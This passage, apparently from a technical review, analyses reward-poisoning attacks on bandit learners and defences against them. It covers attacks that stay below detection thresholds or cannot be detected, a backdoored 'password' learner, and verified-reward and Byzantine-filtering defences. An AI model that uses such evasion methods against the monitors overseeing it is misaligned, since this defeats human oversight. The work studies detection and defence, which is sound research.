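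| Gap Δ_1K | Untouched pulls, σ = 0.1 | Untouched pulls, σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 1,017 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 4,679 |
| 0.05 | 620 | About 21,100 |

For clicks with a gap of 0.2, about 1,017 genuine displays are needed. The number falls to about 460 if m is fixed in advance and the learner accepts a 5 percent chance that the first m rewards mislead it. In that case the tail bound for this single average replaces one of the two radii, and the condition becomes

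Δ_1K > β(m) + √(2σ² log(1/p)/m),

apart from a negligible additional error. With m = 1 and the margin Δ_0 added, this is the gap condition of Wang and colleagues.

At the smallest m, D_m is barely above zero and the limit on target pulls is very high. Suppose the best article on the news site has a gap of 0.10 to the dull one and about 21,100 untouched displays. D_m is then 0.05, and unless the attacker adds clicks to the dull article, the site will show it at most about 112,000 times among a million visitors without an alarm. That is more than a tenth of visitors, but far from the nearly complete control the attacker wants. A site may have that many untouched records if it ran for a while before the attack and its click rates have not drifted.

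Fake data injection leaves the genuine rewards untouched by design. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the risk of detection and suggest auditing individual arms as future work. In the earlier example, their attacker waits for 346 genuine records and then needs about 1,040 zeros to lower the arm's average from 0.8 to 0.2. With σ = 1/2, ten arms and δ = 0.05, the radius after 346 records is 0.16. If the test runs after every record, it raises the alarm after about 200 zeros, when the average has fallen to roughly 0.5. The attacker could stop before then, but the arm's average would still be far above 0.2.

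### What the simulations show

Wang and colleagues tested detection on simulated learners with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and 30 arms over 20,000 rounds. The rewards were normal with σ = 0.1, the arms' true means came from a standard normal distribution, and δ was 0.05. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' UCB attack against UCB1 and their ε-greedy attack against ε-greedy. Across ten bandit problems, the gap Δ_1K doubled from one problem to the next, from β(1)/8 to 64β(1), which is 0.045 to 23 with ten arms. Each experiment ran 20 times.

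They show the detection rates only as plots and describe them as high for both learners. The rates hardly changed with the number of arms or rounds. They attribute this to other arms whose true means were also far above the target's. Most alarms for attacks on UCB1 came just after the learner had pulled every arm once. Alarms for attacks on ε-greedy were more spread out but also clustered at that point.

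A short calculation explains both results for UCB1. After N rounds every arm has one pull and the same bonus, so the learner next pulls the arm with the highest first reward. If this arm is not the target, its average is at least the target's, and the attacker must lower it to 2β(1) + Δ_0 below the target's, where Δ_0 is now the attacker's margin. The average therefore falls by more than β(1) + β(2), and the test raises an alarm in round N + 1. This happens for any gap Δ_1K and any noise, as long as the attacker and the learner use the same radius. The only exceptions are runs in which the target has the highest first reward, which is rare when the arms' means differ by so much more than the noise.

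The high detection rates therefore show that the test cannot miss this attack's first step. They do not test the gap condition, because the test raises an alarm whether or not the condition holds. Six of the ten problems satisfy the condition for p = 0.05 and a small margin, and in the other four the corollary guarantees little detection from arm 1. A better experiment would keep every arm except arm 1 below the target and let the attacker make smaller changes.

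The ε-greedy simulations are even less informative about whether attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues set c to 500, so on average about 85 percent of the 10,000 rounds were random with ten arms, and about 97 percent of the 20,000 rounds with 30 arms. Even an attacker who controlled every non-random round would have got the target pulled only about 2,400 times in the first setting and 1,300 in the second, so none of these runs could show a learner that pulls the target almost always.

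The rates are also imprecise because each problem has only 20 runs. Even an alarm in all 20 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a test that misses one attack in seven. The published plots do not include the false alarm rate, and the simulations do not cover clicks or drifting means.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing the threshold. They set the first reward of arm 1 to 0.2β(1) above or below μ_K + β(1) and used their own attack, which avoids the alarm. When the reward was above the threshold, the attack failed against both UCB1 and ε-greedy. When it was below, the number of target pulls grew in proportion to T and the learner did not detect the attack. Lemma 3 alone would not have ruled out partial success above the threshold in so short a run, because with D = 0.07 and ten arms it allows about 1,440 undetected target pulls in 10,000 rounds.

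## Attacks that cannot be detected from the rewards alone

All the guarantees for UCB1 and ε-greedy depend on arm 1 having at least one unaltered reward. An attacker who is present when the learner first pulls an arm can alter the first reward too, and then the arm's rewards may contain no evidence of the attack.

### Two worlds with the same record

On the news site, the best article has a true click rate of 0.15 and the dull one 0.05. Compare two worlds:

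- An attacker erases each click on the best article with probability 0.9, independently of everything else.
- There is no attacker, and the first article's true click rate is only 0.015.

In both worlds, each display of the first article produces a recorded click with probability 0.015, and each display of the dull article produces one with probability 0.05. Recorded clicks are independent across displays.

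The learner's whole history therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. The learner's first choice depends only on its own rule. Given that choice, the recorded reward has the same distribution in both worlds, so the history after one round does too. The next choice depends only on this history, and the same argument applies to every later round up to T. Any test is a function of the history, so it raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds. If the test's false alarm probability is at most δ in every honest world, it detects this attack with probability at most δ. A test that caught the attack nine times in ten would raise a false alarm just as often on an honest site with such an unpopular article.

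The attack succeeds because the learner does what would be right if the observed clicks were genuine. With an apparent gap of 0.035, UCB1 shows the best article to at most about 101,500 of a million visitors. The attacker erases at most about 13,700 clicks on average, and this number grows only logarithmically with T.

When rewards can take any value, subtracting a constant has the same effect, so the oracle and constant attacks are undetectable in the same sense. To stay undetectable, the shift must begin with the arm's first pull, so a long record from before the intrusion gives an article some protection. But a news site publishes new articles every day, and an intruder already in place can shift their rewards from the first pull.

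*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) compares two worlds that both contain an attacker. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2, and the arms swap roles between the worlds. The attacker erases each success of the better arm with probability Δ/(1/2 + Δ), so both arms appear to give 1 with probability 1/2. Even a learner that knows exactly how the attacker works cannot tell which arm is better. For Δ = 0.1, the attacker erases one success in six, which changes one in ten of the better arm's rewards. The total corruption becomes large because the attacker must continue for as long as the learner keeps pulling that arm. A learner that received a correct alarm would still not know from the alarm alone which arm to choose.

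### Knowledge that can break the tie

Since the rewards are equally likely in both worlds, only outside information can separate them, by ruling out the honest one.

Suppose the site knows that no front-page article has a click rate below 0.04. With σ = 1/2, ten articles and δ = 0.05, the interval around a recorded rate of 0.015 lies entirely below 0.04 after about 21,100 displays, if the noise is neutral. The attack becomes undetectable again if the attacker keeps the apparent rate between 0.04 and 0.05, but the apparent gap to the target is then less than 0.01. The bound on UCB1's displays of the best article exceeds 1.2 million with so small a gap, so the attacker has no guarantee of success within a million visitors. Knowing that all arms have similar means helps the site in the same way, because it limits how far below the target a rival can plausibly appear.

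Knowing an arm's true mean helps detection more. If the site knows from a trusted source that the best article's rate is 0.15, the recorded rate of 0.015 contradicts it after at most about 2,420 displays, with probability at least 1 − δ. The known mean must belong to an arm whose rewards the attacker has to lower. Knowing only the target's mean doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't change the target's rewards.

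A known relation between the arms can rule out some attacks. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some linear bandit problems, in which each arm's mean reward is a linear function of its features, cannot be attacked successfully. Suppose, for example, that a site tests a short, a medium and a long headline, and knows that the click rate changes by the same amount from each length to the next. The medium headline's rate is then the average of the other two, so it can never be the only best choice. An attacker who makes it look better than both of the others produces rewards that contradict the known relation.

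### Attacks that stay below the test's threshold

A constant shift requires the attacker to know the gap or overestimate it. At the first pull of arm 1, the attacker has seen no other rewards, so it has little basis for a guess. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that leaves the first reward from arm 1 unchanged and adapts to it. They call an attack stealthy if, in every environment, their test raises an alarm with probability at most δ. Their attack keeps arm 1's average reward about as low as the test allows and lowers each other rival's rewards by a constant amount.

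Whether it succeeds depends on D = r_1 − μ_K − β(1), the quantity in Lemma 3. Theorem 1 covers UCB1 when D is negative. With probability at least

1 − η − (2/7) · (|D| / (3σ√(log T)))⁷,

the learner pulls the target in all but

(9σ²/D² + 9Nσ²/d²) log T + N − 1

rounds. The attacker chooses η, the allowed probability of failure, and d, a margin for the other rivals. The attack cost is also of order log T.

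With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = η = 0.05, β(1) is 0.36. If arm 1's first reward is 0.26 above the target's mean and d = 0.3, the algorithm pulls the target in at least 9,816 of 10,000 rounds. The theorem limits the attack cost to about 380, plus about ten times the sum of the gaps between arm 1 and the other rivals. Theorem 2 gives a similar result for ε-greedy, with the same threshold and a probability of at least 1 − 3η, but its cost bound grows like 1/D⁴ near the threshold instead of 1/D². As published, the attack puts arm 1's average exactly where the test raises an alarm, so the proof needs a slightly smaller shift, which makes no practical difference.

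Lemma 3 and Theorem 1 have the same threshold because r_1 − β(1) is the lowest level at which arm 1's average can settle without triggering an alarm. If this level is below the target arm's mean, the attacker can hold arm 1's average there, and UCB1 almost stops pulling arm 1.

When the first reward is genuine and the noise is normal, the attacker's condition holds in about 95 percent of runs if the gap is 0.2 and in about 8 percent if it is 0.5. The attacker doesn't know the target's mean, so it can't be sure in advance which case it faces. But a failed attempt is as hard to detect as a successful one, so the attacker can try anyway.

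The homogeneity test may not be the best possible, even though the threshold matches. After two pulls, an arm's average has moved by only half the difference between the two rewards. The test therefore accepts a second reward up to 2β(1) + 2β(2) below the first, which is 1.28 in the example, or nearly 13σ. Normal noise almost never produces such a drop. The published attack exploits this tolerance, so a check on individual rewards would expose the attack.

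A better test would help much less against an attacker who subtracts a constant from every reward after an arm's first. The first reward is then the only genuine one, and the test can do little more than compare it with the average of the later rewards. With normal noise and a 5 percent false alarm probability divided among ten arms, a single comparison after many pulls can flag a difference above about 2.6σ, while the homogeneity test's threshold is 3.6σ. Most of that threshold therefore comes from having only one genuine reward. An attacker who subtracts the constant from the first reward too can make it any size without being detected.

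### Does the threshold protect every good learner?

Wang and colleagues show that low regret alone is not enough, by constructing a learner that in effect contains a password. It normally runs UCB1, but if its first reward exactly equals one of N preset numbers, it switches to a second mode and pulls the arm assigned to that number. At rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, it stays in this mode only if the reward equals another preset number. After each successful check, it tosses a coin to choose between the assigned arm and a neighbouring one, and the outcome determines which number the next check requires.

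Genuine rewards might match the password by chance, especially if they take only a few values. The coin tosses make a long run of matches unlikely, so the probability that the learner leaves this mode at round t is at most 4/t. This adds only about four expected pulls per check, so each inferior arm still gets a logarithmic number of pulls on average. An attacker who knows the password can get the target pulled in nearly all of a million rounds by altering only 20 rewards.

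The published proof that the test misses this attack has a gap. Some of the altered rewards belong to the target, and the preset numbers may be far from its genuine rewards. Hiding the password in the last decimal places should fix this, because the attacker would then change each reward only slightly.

Wang and colleagues get a positive result by limiting the role of the learner's own randomness. They consider learners whose regret must grow more slowly than T whenever all averages stay within a given distance of the true means, regardless of the learner's random choices. UCB1 is one such learner. For Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and a variant of the password learner, this holds only with high probability over those choices.

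For the stricter class, Theorem 3 limits undetected target pulls if D' = r_1 − μ_K − 2β(1) is positive. With high probability, they are at most

max{ g(T)/(νD'), 16σ² log T/D'², 2C(T)/D' },

where g(T) is the learner's regret limit and ν is a constant between 0 and 1/2. If there is no alarm, the intervals of each arm have a common point, and the record could have come from an honest world with these points as the means. A good learner would do well in that world. Since arm 1's point is well above the target's, it cannot pull the target too often.

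The factor of 2 in the threshold seems unnecessary. The proof uses β(1) as the radius of the target's interval, but the actual radius is close to zero after many pulls. Using the actual radius lowers the threshold to β(1) for large T, although this is derived from the proof and is not a published result. The proof also needs a single regret bound that holds for every attack-free environment that the observed rewards could resemble, which the definition of the class does not guarantee.

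The password learner shows that adding this test does not protect every learner with low regret. We can infer little from it about algorithms in use, because its weakness comes from a rule that no designer would include by accident. Anyone able to plant that rule in the code could probably control the choices directly. By Lemma 4, ε-greedy has the threshold β(1) even though it is outside the stricter class, so random choices alone do not make a learner vulnerable. For Thompson sampling, these results establish neither a threshold nor an attack that always succeeds undetected. Theorem 3 also adds little in practice, since the only familiar algorithm that Wang and colleagues place in its class is UCB1, which Lemma 3 already covers.

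### Choosing δ, and whether to hide it

A smaller δ widens the intervals, which gives the attacker more room to avoid detection. The table shows this for ten arms, σ = 0.1, normal noise and a gap of 0.5. The last column gives the share of runs in which the attack by Wang and colleagues can succeed because a genuine first reward falls below the threshold.

| False alarm limit δ | Threshold β(1) | Runs open to the attack |
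|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 33% |
| 0.000001 | 0.59 | 81% |

Reducing the false alarm limit δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent quadruples the share of vulnerable runs. This is a poor choice if attacks are common and each alarm is easy to investigate.

The definition of a stealthy attack also depends on δ. With δ = 0.2, an attack can trigger the alarm in one run in five and still count as stealthy. The test's actual false alarm rate is below δ, so such an attack could cause many more alarms than clean data would. An operator who compares alarm rates across many sites might notice the difference.

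Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows δ, and suggest that in practice the attacker would tune it. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) goes further, assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the environment and the learner's algorithm, on the grounds that a strong attacker is more realistic.

Keeping δ secret helps only a little. An attacker who doesn't know it can assume a large value such as 0.5 and be more cautious than necessary. If the true δ is 0.05, the attacker then uses a threshold of 0.29 instead of 0.36. For a gap of 0.2, this reduces the share of runs open to the attack from about 95 to 81 percent. Secrecy does not help against a constant shift from the first pull, which is undetectable at any δ.

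### Why regret is a poor alarm

An operator cannot detect an attack by measuring the learner's regret, because regret depends on the true means, which the learner cannot observe. In the example with erased clicks, the site loses at least 89,800 clicks on average by showing the dull article. But the dull article has the higher recorded click rate, so the learner appears to lose at most about 3,600 clicks by exploring the other one.

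Even the true regret may not reveal serious harm. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study platforms that divide exposure among creators or sellers. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information about each visitor before it chooses an arm. Their fairness rule allows one arm to be more likely to be chosen than another only if its expected reward for that visitor is higher. They report a covert attack whose total change to the rewards stays constant as T grows, up to logarithmic factors. Under this attack, the number of unfair decisions is proportional to T, while regret grows at the same order as it did without the attack.

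Regret can stay low even when exposure is distorted, because it weighs each wrong choice by the reward lost. Suppose two writers' articles have click rates of 0.1500 and 0.1499. If the site always shows the second, it loses only 100 clicks per million visitors on average, but the first writer loses the entire audience. Zhang and Wang warn that monitoring rewards or regret alone may fail to reveal such distortions. A platform that cares about exposure therefore has to monitor it separately.

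The homogeneity test's gap condition offers almost no protection here either. For two arms with equal means, σ = 0.1 and the same ten-arm threshold, a genuine first reward exceeds μ_K + β(1) in only about 1 in 6,300 runs.

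## Detection with verified rewards and other learners' data

To detect a shift that starts with an arm's first pull, a learner needs a reliable estimate of the arm's true mean. It can request verified rewards from that arm, or compare its own average rewards with those of other learners that pull the same arms.

### Comparing verified and unverified rewards

Suppose the learner has m verified and n unverified rewards from one arm. It decides whether to verify a pull before it sees the reward, so without an attack both groups are samples from the arm's true reward distribution. The test raises an alarm when the two averages differ by at least β(m) + β(n). Each arm now has two averages, so the radius β must use 2N instead of N to keep the probability of any false alarm at δ or less.

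If the attacker subtracts a constant c from every unverified reward, the reasoning behind the one-arm condition applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test raises an alarm once

c ≥ 2β(m) + 2β(n).

This two-sample condition is derived from the confidence radius and is not a published result. Verified rewards serve the same purpose as the untouched first pulls in the earlier condition, but they can come at any time. The learner also keeps them out of the unverified average, so they do not slow that average's fall.

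In the erased-clicks example, the best article's recorded rate falls from 0.15 to 0.015. The recorded clicks still satisfy the noise bound for σ = 1/2, so the condition applies with c = 0.135. With ten articles and δ = 0.05, an alarm is certain after about 11,350 verified and 11,350 unverified displays. With 100,000 unverified displays, about 3,900 verified ones are enough, but no amount of unverified data brings that number below about 2,500.

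To make the best article look worse than the dull one, the attacker must shift its rate by more than 0.10. About 21,700 verified and 21,700 unverified displays guarantee an alarm for any such constant shift. However, about 21,100 verified displays of each article are enough to rank the two without unverified data.

An audit that compares the recorded reward with the true reward for the same pull is far more efficient, because noise no longer matters and a single mismatch exposes the change. The attacker in the example falsifies 13.5 percent of the article's records, so 21 randomly chosen audits have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. This works only if the attacker does not know in advance which records the site will audit. Accidental logging errors also cause mismatches, so a real site would have to allow for some.

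### Learning from verified rewards alone

In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) use verified rewards to protect the learner's choices rather than to detect attacks. They consider reward attacks that keep every reward between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner receives either the possibly altered reward or, for a penalty, the true one.

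Limiting rewards to this range already forces an attacker to change them by a larger total to defeat UCB. In Rangi and colleagues' version of UCB, an arm with fewer than log(t/2) pulls has an index above 2.8 late in the run, while an arm with more than about 8 log t pulls has an index below 2, whatever its rewards. With ten arms, UCB therefore pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times from about round 644,000 on. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker needs a total change of order log T to cause regret proportional to T. Attacks that need a total change of only order √(log T) require rewards outside the range.

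Their simplest defence, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), verifies every pull until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the horizon and ignores all further rewards. A wrong choice adds at most T to the regret, so errors add at most 1 to the expected regret. The regret is of order Σ_i log T/Δ_i, the same as without an attack, and the expected number of verifications is of order Σ_i log T/Δ_i².

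The constants matter in practice. Suppose one of ten articles has a click rate of 0.15 and the other nine have 0.05 each. The site shows the articles in turn and verifies every record until one article's interval, with radius β, lies above all the others. For a million visitors and δ = 10⁻⁶, this takes at most about 304,000 verified displays, or about 70,000 if the noise is neutral.

Secure-ETC may still be exploring when the horizon ends, so Rangi and colleagues also offer Secure-UCB. It works as follows, with n_i the number of verified rewards from arm i:

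1. Pull every arm once and verify each reward.
2. Pull the arm with the largest verified average plus √(400 log T/n_i).
3. Estimate the smallest gap by subtracting the highest upper bound among the other arms from the best arm's lower bound. These bounds lie √(3 log T/n_i) from the verified averages, and a negative result counts as zero.
4. Verify the reward if n_i is at most 1200 log T divided by the square of this estimate. Otherwise discard it.
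5. Return to step 2.

While the estimated gap is zero, the algorithm verifies every reward. With high probability, the estimate never exceeds the true smallest gap, and each inferior arm i collects at most 900 log T/Δ_i² + 1 verified rewards. That is too few to pass the limit in step 4, so only the best arm is pulled without verification. Regret and the expected number of verifications each have the same order as for Secure-ETC, no matter how much the attacker changes the rewards.

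An unverified pull changes none of the quantities in these steps, so after the first one the algorithm as listed repeats the same arm until the end. In effect, it also explores and then commits. For the ten articles and a million visitors, the limit in step 4 is at least 1.66 million, so Secure-UCB would verify every display. With 100 million visitors and neutral noise, it would stop verifying after about 6.2 million displays.

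Any algorithm needs at least order log T verifications to guarantee logarithmic regret over T rounds. In the proof, the attacker sets every unverified reward to 0, so only verified rewards carry information. After n verifications, the probability of choosing a wrong arm is still at least about exp(−n·D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions of two arms. Logarithmic regret requires this probability to fall to about (log T)/T, so n must be of order (log T)/D. For the two click rates and a million visitors, (log T)/D is only about 270, so the bound does not rule out schemes that need far fewer verifications than current ones.

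Neither algorithm needs to detect the attack. A site could run Secure-UCB under constant attack, earn nearly as much as without one, and never learn that someone was altering its records. Secure-UCB also gathers little data for the two-sample test, because the winning arm is the only one it pulls without verification. To check the other arms, the site would have to collect unverified rewards from them on purpose.

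### A fixed verification budget

If the learner can verify only B rewards and the attacker can change all the others, Rangi and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least a constant times T√(N/B). Their attacker replaces each unverified reward with a fair coin toss. One of the N arms has a mean of 1/2 + ¼√(N/B) and the rest have a mean of 1/2, a gap too small to detect with B/N verified rewards per arm. With ten arms and B = 10,000, the gap is about 0.008. This bound doesn't contradict the logarithmic results, which hold the gap fixed as T grows. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and verifications is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case.

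Their third algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, assumes a weaker attacker who acts before the learner draws an arm and makes a total change of at most C. It builds on BARBAR, which tolerates limited corruption without verification. The first B/N pulls of each arm are verified, and their average becomes an anchor. Later on, the algorithm limits each new estimate of the arm's mean to a window around the anchor. The half-width of this window is

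Δ̂_i/16 + √(log(2/p)/(2B/N)),

where Δ̂_i is the current estimate of the arm's gap and p is an error probability. With ten arms, B = 10,000 and p = 0.05, the second term is 0.043. However much the attacker changes, it cannot push the estimate out of the window.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is N·min{C, T√(N/B)} + Σ_i 1/Δ_i. Without verification, regret of order C is unavoidable, so the verification budget helps when C is large. The proof also includes a term of up to B for the verified pulls, which the stated theorem omits. The constants in the bound are so large that, with ten arms and a million rounds, the part that depends on B improves on the trivial bound T only when B exceeds 10¹⁷. The theorem therefore describes how regret scales but is of little use for estimating regret under a realistic budget.

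The window could also be used to detect tampering, although Secure-BARBAR uses it only to correct estimates. By the same proof, clean estimates all stay inside their windows except with a small probability, at most δ plus p for each arm, where δ is the algorithm's other error parameter, so an estimate outside its window is evidence of tampering. For an attacker who sees the chosen arm before attacking, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar scheme that requires knowing C, and leave the case of unknown C open.

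### Filtering the reports of several learners

Ten news sites that show the same articles could pool their averages, as long as an attacker controls only some of them. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies a network of learners in which some are Byzantine, meaning they can report anything, including different things to different neighbours. Its algorithm, DeMABAR, assumes a known limit α < 1/2 on the share of bad reports that any learner receives.

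At the end of each epoch, a learner with v reports on an arm removes the αv highest and the αv lowest, then averages the rest. Suppose seven honest sites report click rates between 0.14 and 0.165 for the best article, and three attacked sites report 0.015. With α = 0.3, the filter removes the three false reports and the three highest honest ones. The remaining four average about 0.146, compared with 0.111 for all ten.

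A false report can survive the filter only if its value lies within the range of the honest reports, because the filter has removed at least one honest report above it and one below it. This argument fails if half or more of the reports are false, because the attacker can then make the honest reports look extreme.

The regret bound for each honest learner is of order

(log(VT))² / ((1 − 2α)v) · Σ_i 1/Δ_i

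plus a smaller term, where V is the number of learners. Here v is the smallest number of reports that the learner or any of its neighbours receives. A lower bound that Hu and colleagues quote from earlier work has the same factor (1 − 2α)v, but only one logarithm. With ten reports and α = 0.3, cooperation is worth at most about four honest learners. A learner on its own can achieve regret of order log T · Σ_i 1/Δ_i, so the guarantee improves on this only when (1 − 2α)v exceeds roughly log(VT). With a million rounds and α = 0.3, that takes about 40 reports or more, ignoring constants. In the experiments with Byzantine learners, where each honest learner had at most one bad neighbour, an algorithm that learned alone did about as well as DeMABAR.

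The benefit probably stops growing in very large groups. If 30 percent of the reports are extremely low, the filter removes them together with the highest honest reports, so the average of the remaining reports is too low. With normal noise and many learners, the error stays at about 0.69 times the standard error of a single learner's report as more join.

Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, find a floor of this kind when a share α of V learners is adversarial and a central server collects the reports. For mean rewards that are linear in d features, they prove regret of order (α + 1/√V)√(dT) per honest learner, up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound. Adding learners shrinks the 1/√V term but not α.

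### When disagreement identifies the source

DeMABAR's filter discards extreme reports but does not identify who is at fault, since most of the reports it removes may be honest. Identifying a dishonest learner requires confidence intervals. Suppose each learner reports its average for an arm with a confidence radius, computed with VN in place of N. With probability at least 1 − δ, all honest intervals contain the arm's true mean, so they all overlap. If two learners' intervals do not overlap, at least one report is false, but nobody can tell which. If one learner's interval does not overlap those of more than αv others, at least one of those others is honest, so the first learner's data must be false.

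This rule also follows from the confidence radius and is not a published result. With ten sites, ten articles and the erased clicks, it is certain to identify an attacked site once every site has displayed the article about 12,100 times. The site may have falsified its own records, or an intruder may have changed them. If the attacker erases the same share of clicks at every site, the reports agree and the rule detects nothing.

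Genuine differences between learners are a more common problem, because one site's readers may like different articles from another's. In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) consider a single system whose users form unknown clusters, with the same preferences within each cluster. Corrupted users behave normally most of the time but occasionally give false feedback, and the total change they can make to the feedback is limited.

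The algorithm first links all users, then removes the link between two users when their estimated preferences differ by more than noise and corruption could explain. The groups that remain linked are the inferred clusters. For each user, the detector compares two estimates:

- The user's own preferences, from an ordinary regression that gives all feedback equal weight.
- The cluster's preferences, from a regression that gives less weight to feedback about which the algorithm is uncertain.

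The detector flags the user if the two are too far apart. Wang, Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for it and report high accuracy on synthetic and real data. The method relies on correct clusters and on mostly genuine feedback within each one. As in the single-arm problem, a user who lies consistently from the start looks like an honest user with different tastes.

### Sharing verified rewards

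Honest learners can divide the cost of verification among themselves. In the cooperative setting of Shi, a team of V learners verifies ν rewards in total and broadcasts them. Each arm gets a certificate, a confidence interval based only on verified rewards. When one arm's lower bound reaches or exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the whole team commits to it. For a single kind of reward, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

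ν ≥ 8N log(2NVT/δ)/Δ²,

apart from rounding, where Δ is the smallest gap. Ten sites with ten articles, a million visitors each, a gap of 0.10 and δ = 0.05 need about 177,000 verified displays together, less than 2 percent of their traffic. If the team verifies from the start, its regret is at most ν times the largest gap, however much the attacker changes the other rewards.

Shi also argues that sharing every raw reward, instead of totals or recommendations, can multiply the damage from corruption by V, because each false reward then enters V separate averages. The lower-bound proof does not establish this, since its attacker may on average need up to V/8 times the permitted corruption. All learners would also average the same pooled rewards, just as they do when they share totals. Shi's simulations show the V-fold growth, but it could come from the wider intervals that learners use when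 they share raw rewards.

The certificates assume reliable broadcasts and honest senders. A Byzantine learner could invent rewards and broadcast them as verified, so a team that cannot trust its members also needs a way to authenticate the rewards they broadcast.

### What verification requires

Rangi and colleagues suggest obtaining verified rewards through a secure channel between the environment and the learner, or by auditing the data. A news site could have a separate system record a random sample of clicks, or check reported purchases against payment records. The sample must come from the same population of visitors as the rest of the data. If the site verifies only logged-in readers, who may click more often, the two-sample test can raise a false alarm.

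A secure channel protects a record only after someone has created it. The fake accounts in the attack by Zeng and colleagues submit ratings that arrive exactly as sent, so a check on transmission would pass them all. Catching them requires verifying that a real customer gave each rating, which is slower and more expensive than checking transmission.

If the attacker can also alter the verified rewards, and shifts them by the same amount as the unverified ones, the two averages agree and the attack is undetectable again. Secure-ETC and Secure-UCB are then easy to attack, because the attacker only has to control the verified rewards until the algorithm commits to the wrong arm. After that, the algorithm ignores all further rewards, so the attacker doesn't need to change them. If the attacker can alter only the verified rewards, the two-sample test can still raise an alarm, but the learner may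 distrust the unaltered rewards instead.

An attacker with limited access to the verified rewards does less damage. If the attacker can change an arm's verified rewards by at most C in total, the learner can account for this by widening the radius for those rewards to β(m) + C/m. In the example with 100,000 unverified displays, allowing for 100 falsified clicks in the verified sample raises the number of verified displays needed from about 3,900 to about 7,300.

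## What a learner can do after an alarm or without one

A learner can keep learning under attack by widening its confidence radius to allow for falsified rewards, or by changing its algorithm when a test raises an alarm. The guarantees that Wang, Wang and Wang prove for the homogeneity test cover the alarm but not the learner's response to it. An older line of work built the response into the learner.

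### An alarm that changes the algorithm

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) introduces SAO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal"), an algorithm with low regret both when each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution and when an adversary chooses them. SAO starts as an ordinary bandit learner and checks whether the rewards still look random. If a check fails, it switches permanently to Exp3.P, a randomised algorithm whose regret bound holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1.

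The version for two arms shows how the checks work. Let L = 12 log T.

1. **Exploration.** The learner picks an arm by a fair coin toss until the estimated means differ by at least 24L/√t. Call this round τ, and the arm that is ahead the leader.
2. **Exploitation.** In each later round t, it pulls the other arm with probability τ/(2t) and the leader otherwise.
3. **Adversarial phase.** If a consistency condition fails, it runs Exp3.P for the rest of the horizon.

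The conditions use two estimates for each arm. One is the plain average of the rewards received. The other divides each reward by the probability with which the learner pulled that arm in that round, then divides the sum by t, to estimate the average reward the arm would have given over all rounds so far. Most of the trailing arm's pulls come early, so its plain average mainly reflects early rewards, while the weighted estimate counts all rounds equally. If the arm improves later, the two estimates diverge.

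SAO requires the leader's two estimates to agree within 6L/√t and the other arm's two estimates to agree within 6L/√τ. The leader's weighted estimate must also remain above the other arm's by 8L/√τ to 40L/√τ.

These conditions limit the harm before an alarm. While they hold, with high probability the leader really is the better arm so far. The learner's average reward from the leader is at most order L/√t below the average it would have given if pulled in every round, so up to t pulls lose at most order L√t. A pull of the other arm loses at most order L/√τ on average, and the learner makes at most order τ log T such pulls. The total loss before an alarm is therefore at most order √t (log T)².

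For N arms, the expected regret of SAO is of order

N log N (log T)² / Δ

on a stochastic problem with smallest gap Δ, and of order

√(NT) · (log T)^(3/2) · log N

against an adversary. Bubeck and Slivkins describe their algorithm as a theoretical proof of concept, and its constants bear this out. With ten articles and a gap of 0.10, SAO drops its first article only after about nine million displays, if the noise is neutral. Among a million visitors it would show all ten equally often and lose about 90,000 clicks. While all articles remain in play, both estimates weight every reward equally, so tampering cannot pull them far apart and the checks raise no alarm.

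### Repeated weak tests

*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) reduced the stochastic regret to order Σ_i log T/Δ_i, which leaves very few pulls for checking demoted arms. Its algorithm, SAPO, therefore uses tests that are often wrong. When SAPO demotes an arm, it records the arm's average and an estimate Δ̃ of its gap. It then tests the arm in phases that each have about the same expected number of pulls, of order 1/Δ̃².

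If a test finds no deviation, the next phase is twice as long, so the pulls become rarer. If it finds one, the next phase is half as long, down to a minimum. Each test has a constant chance of a false alarm and of a missed change. SAPO switches to Exp3.P only after one arm has failed a number of tests proportional to log T, which makes a false switch very unlikely. Other checks can also trigger a switch directly.

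Against an adversary, SAPO's pseudo-regret is of order N√(T log T). Auer and Chiang attribute the extra factor of √N over the usual rate to their analysis. The guarantee is for an average over runs, so gains in some runs may offset large losses in a few others.

They also prove that a learner that explores very little cannot guarantee regret near √T in almost every run against an adversary. Suppose a learner's stochastic regret grows more slowly than (log T)². Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/8 and otherwise 0. If the horizon is divided into roughly log T phases, each three times as long as the last, the learner must pull arm 2 only rarely in at least one of them. The adversary raises arm 2's probability to 5/8 from that phase on. Because the learner pulls arm 2 so rarely, it may miss the change for the whole phase, with a probability that shrinks only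 like T^(−ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. Its regret in such a run can be nearly proportional to T.

### Deviation detection with comparisons

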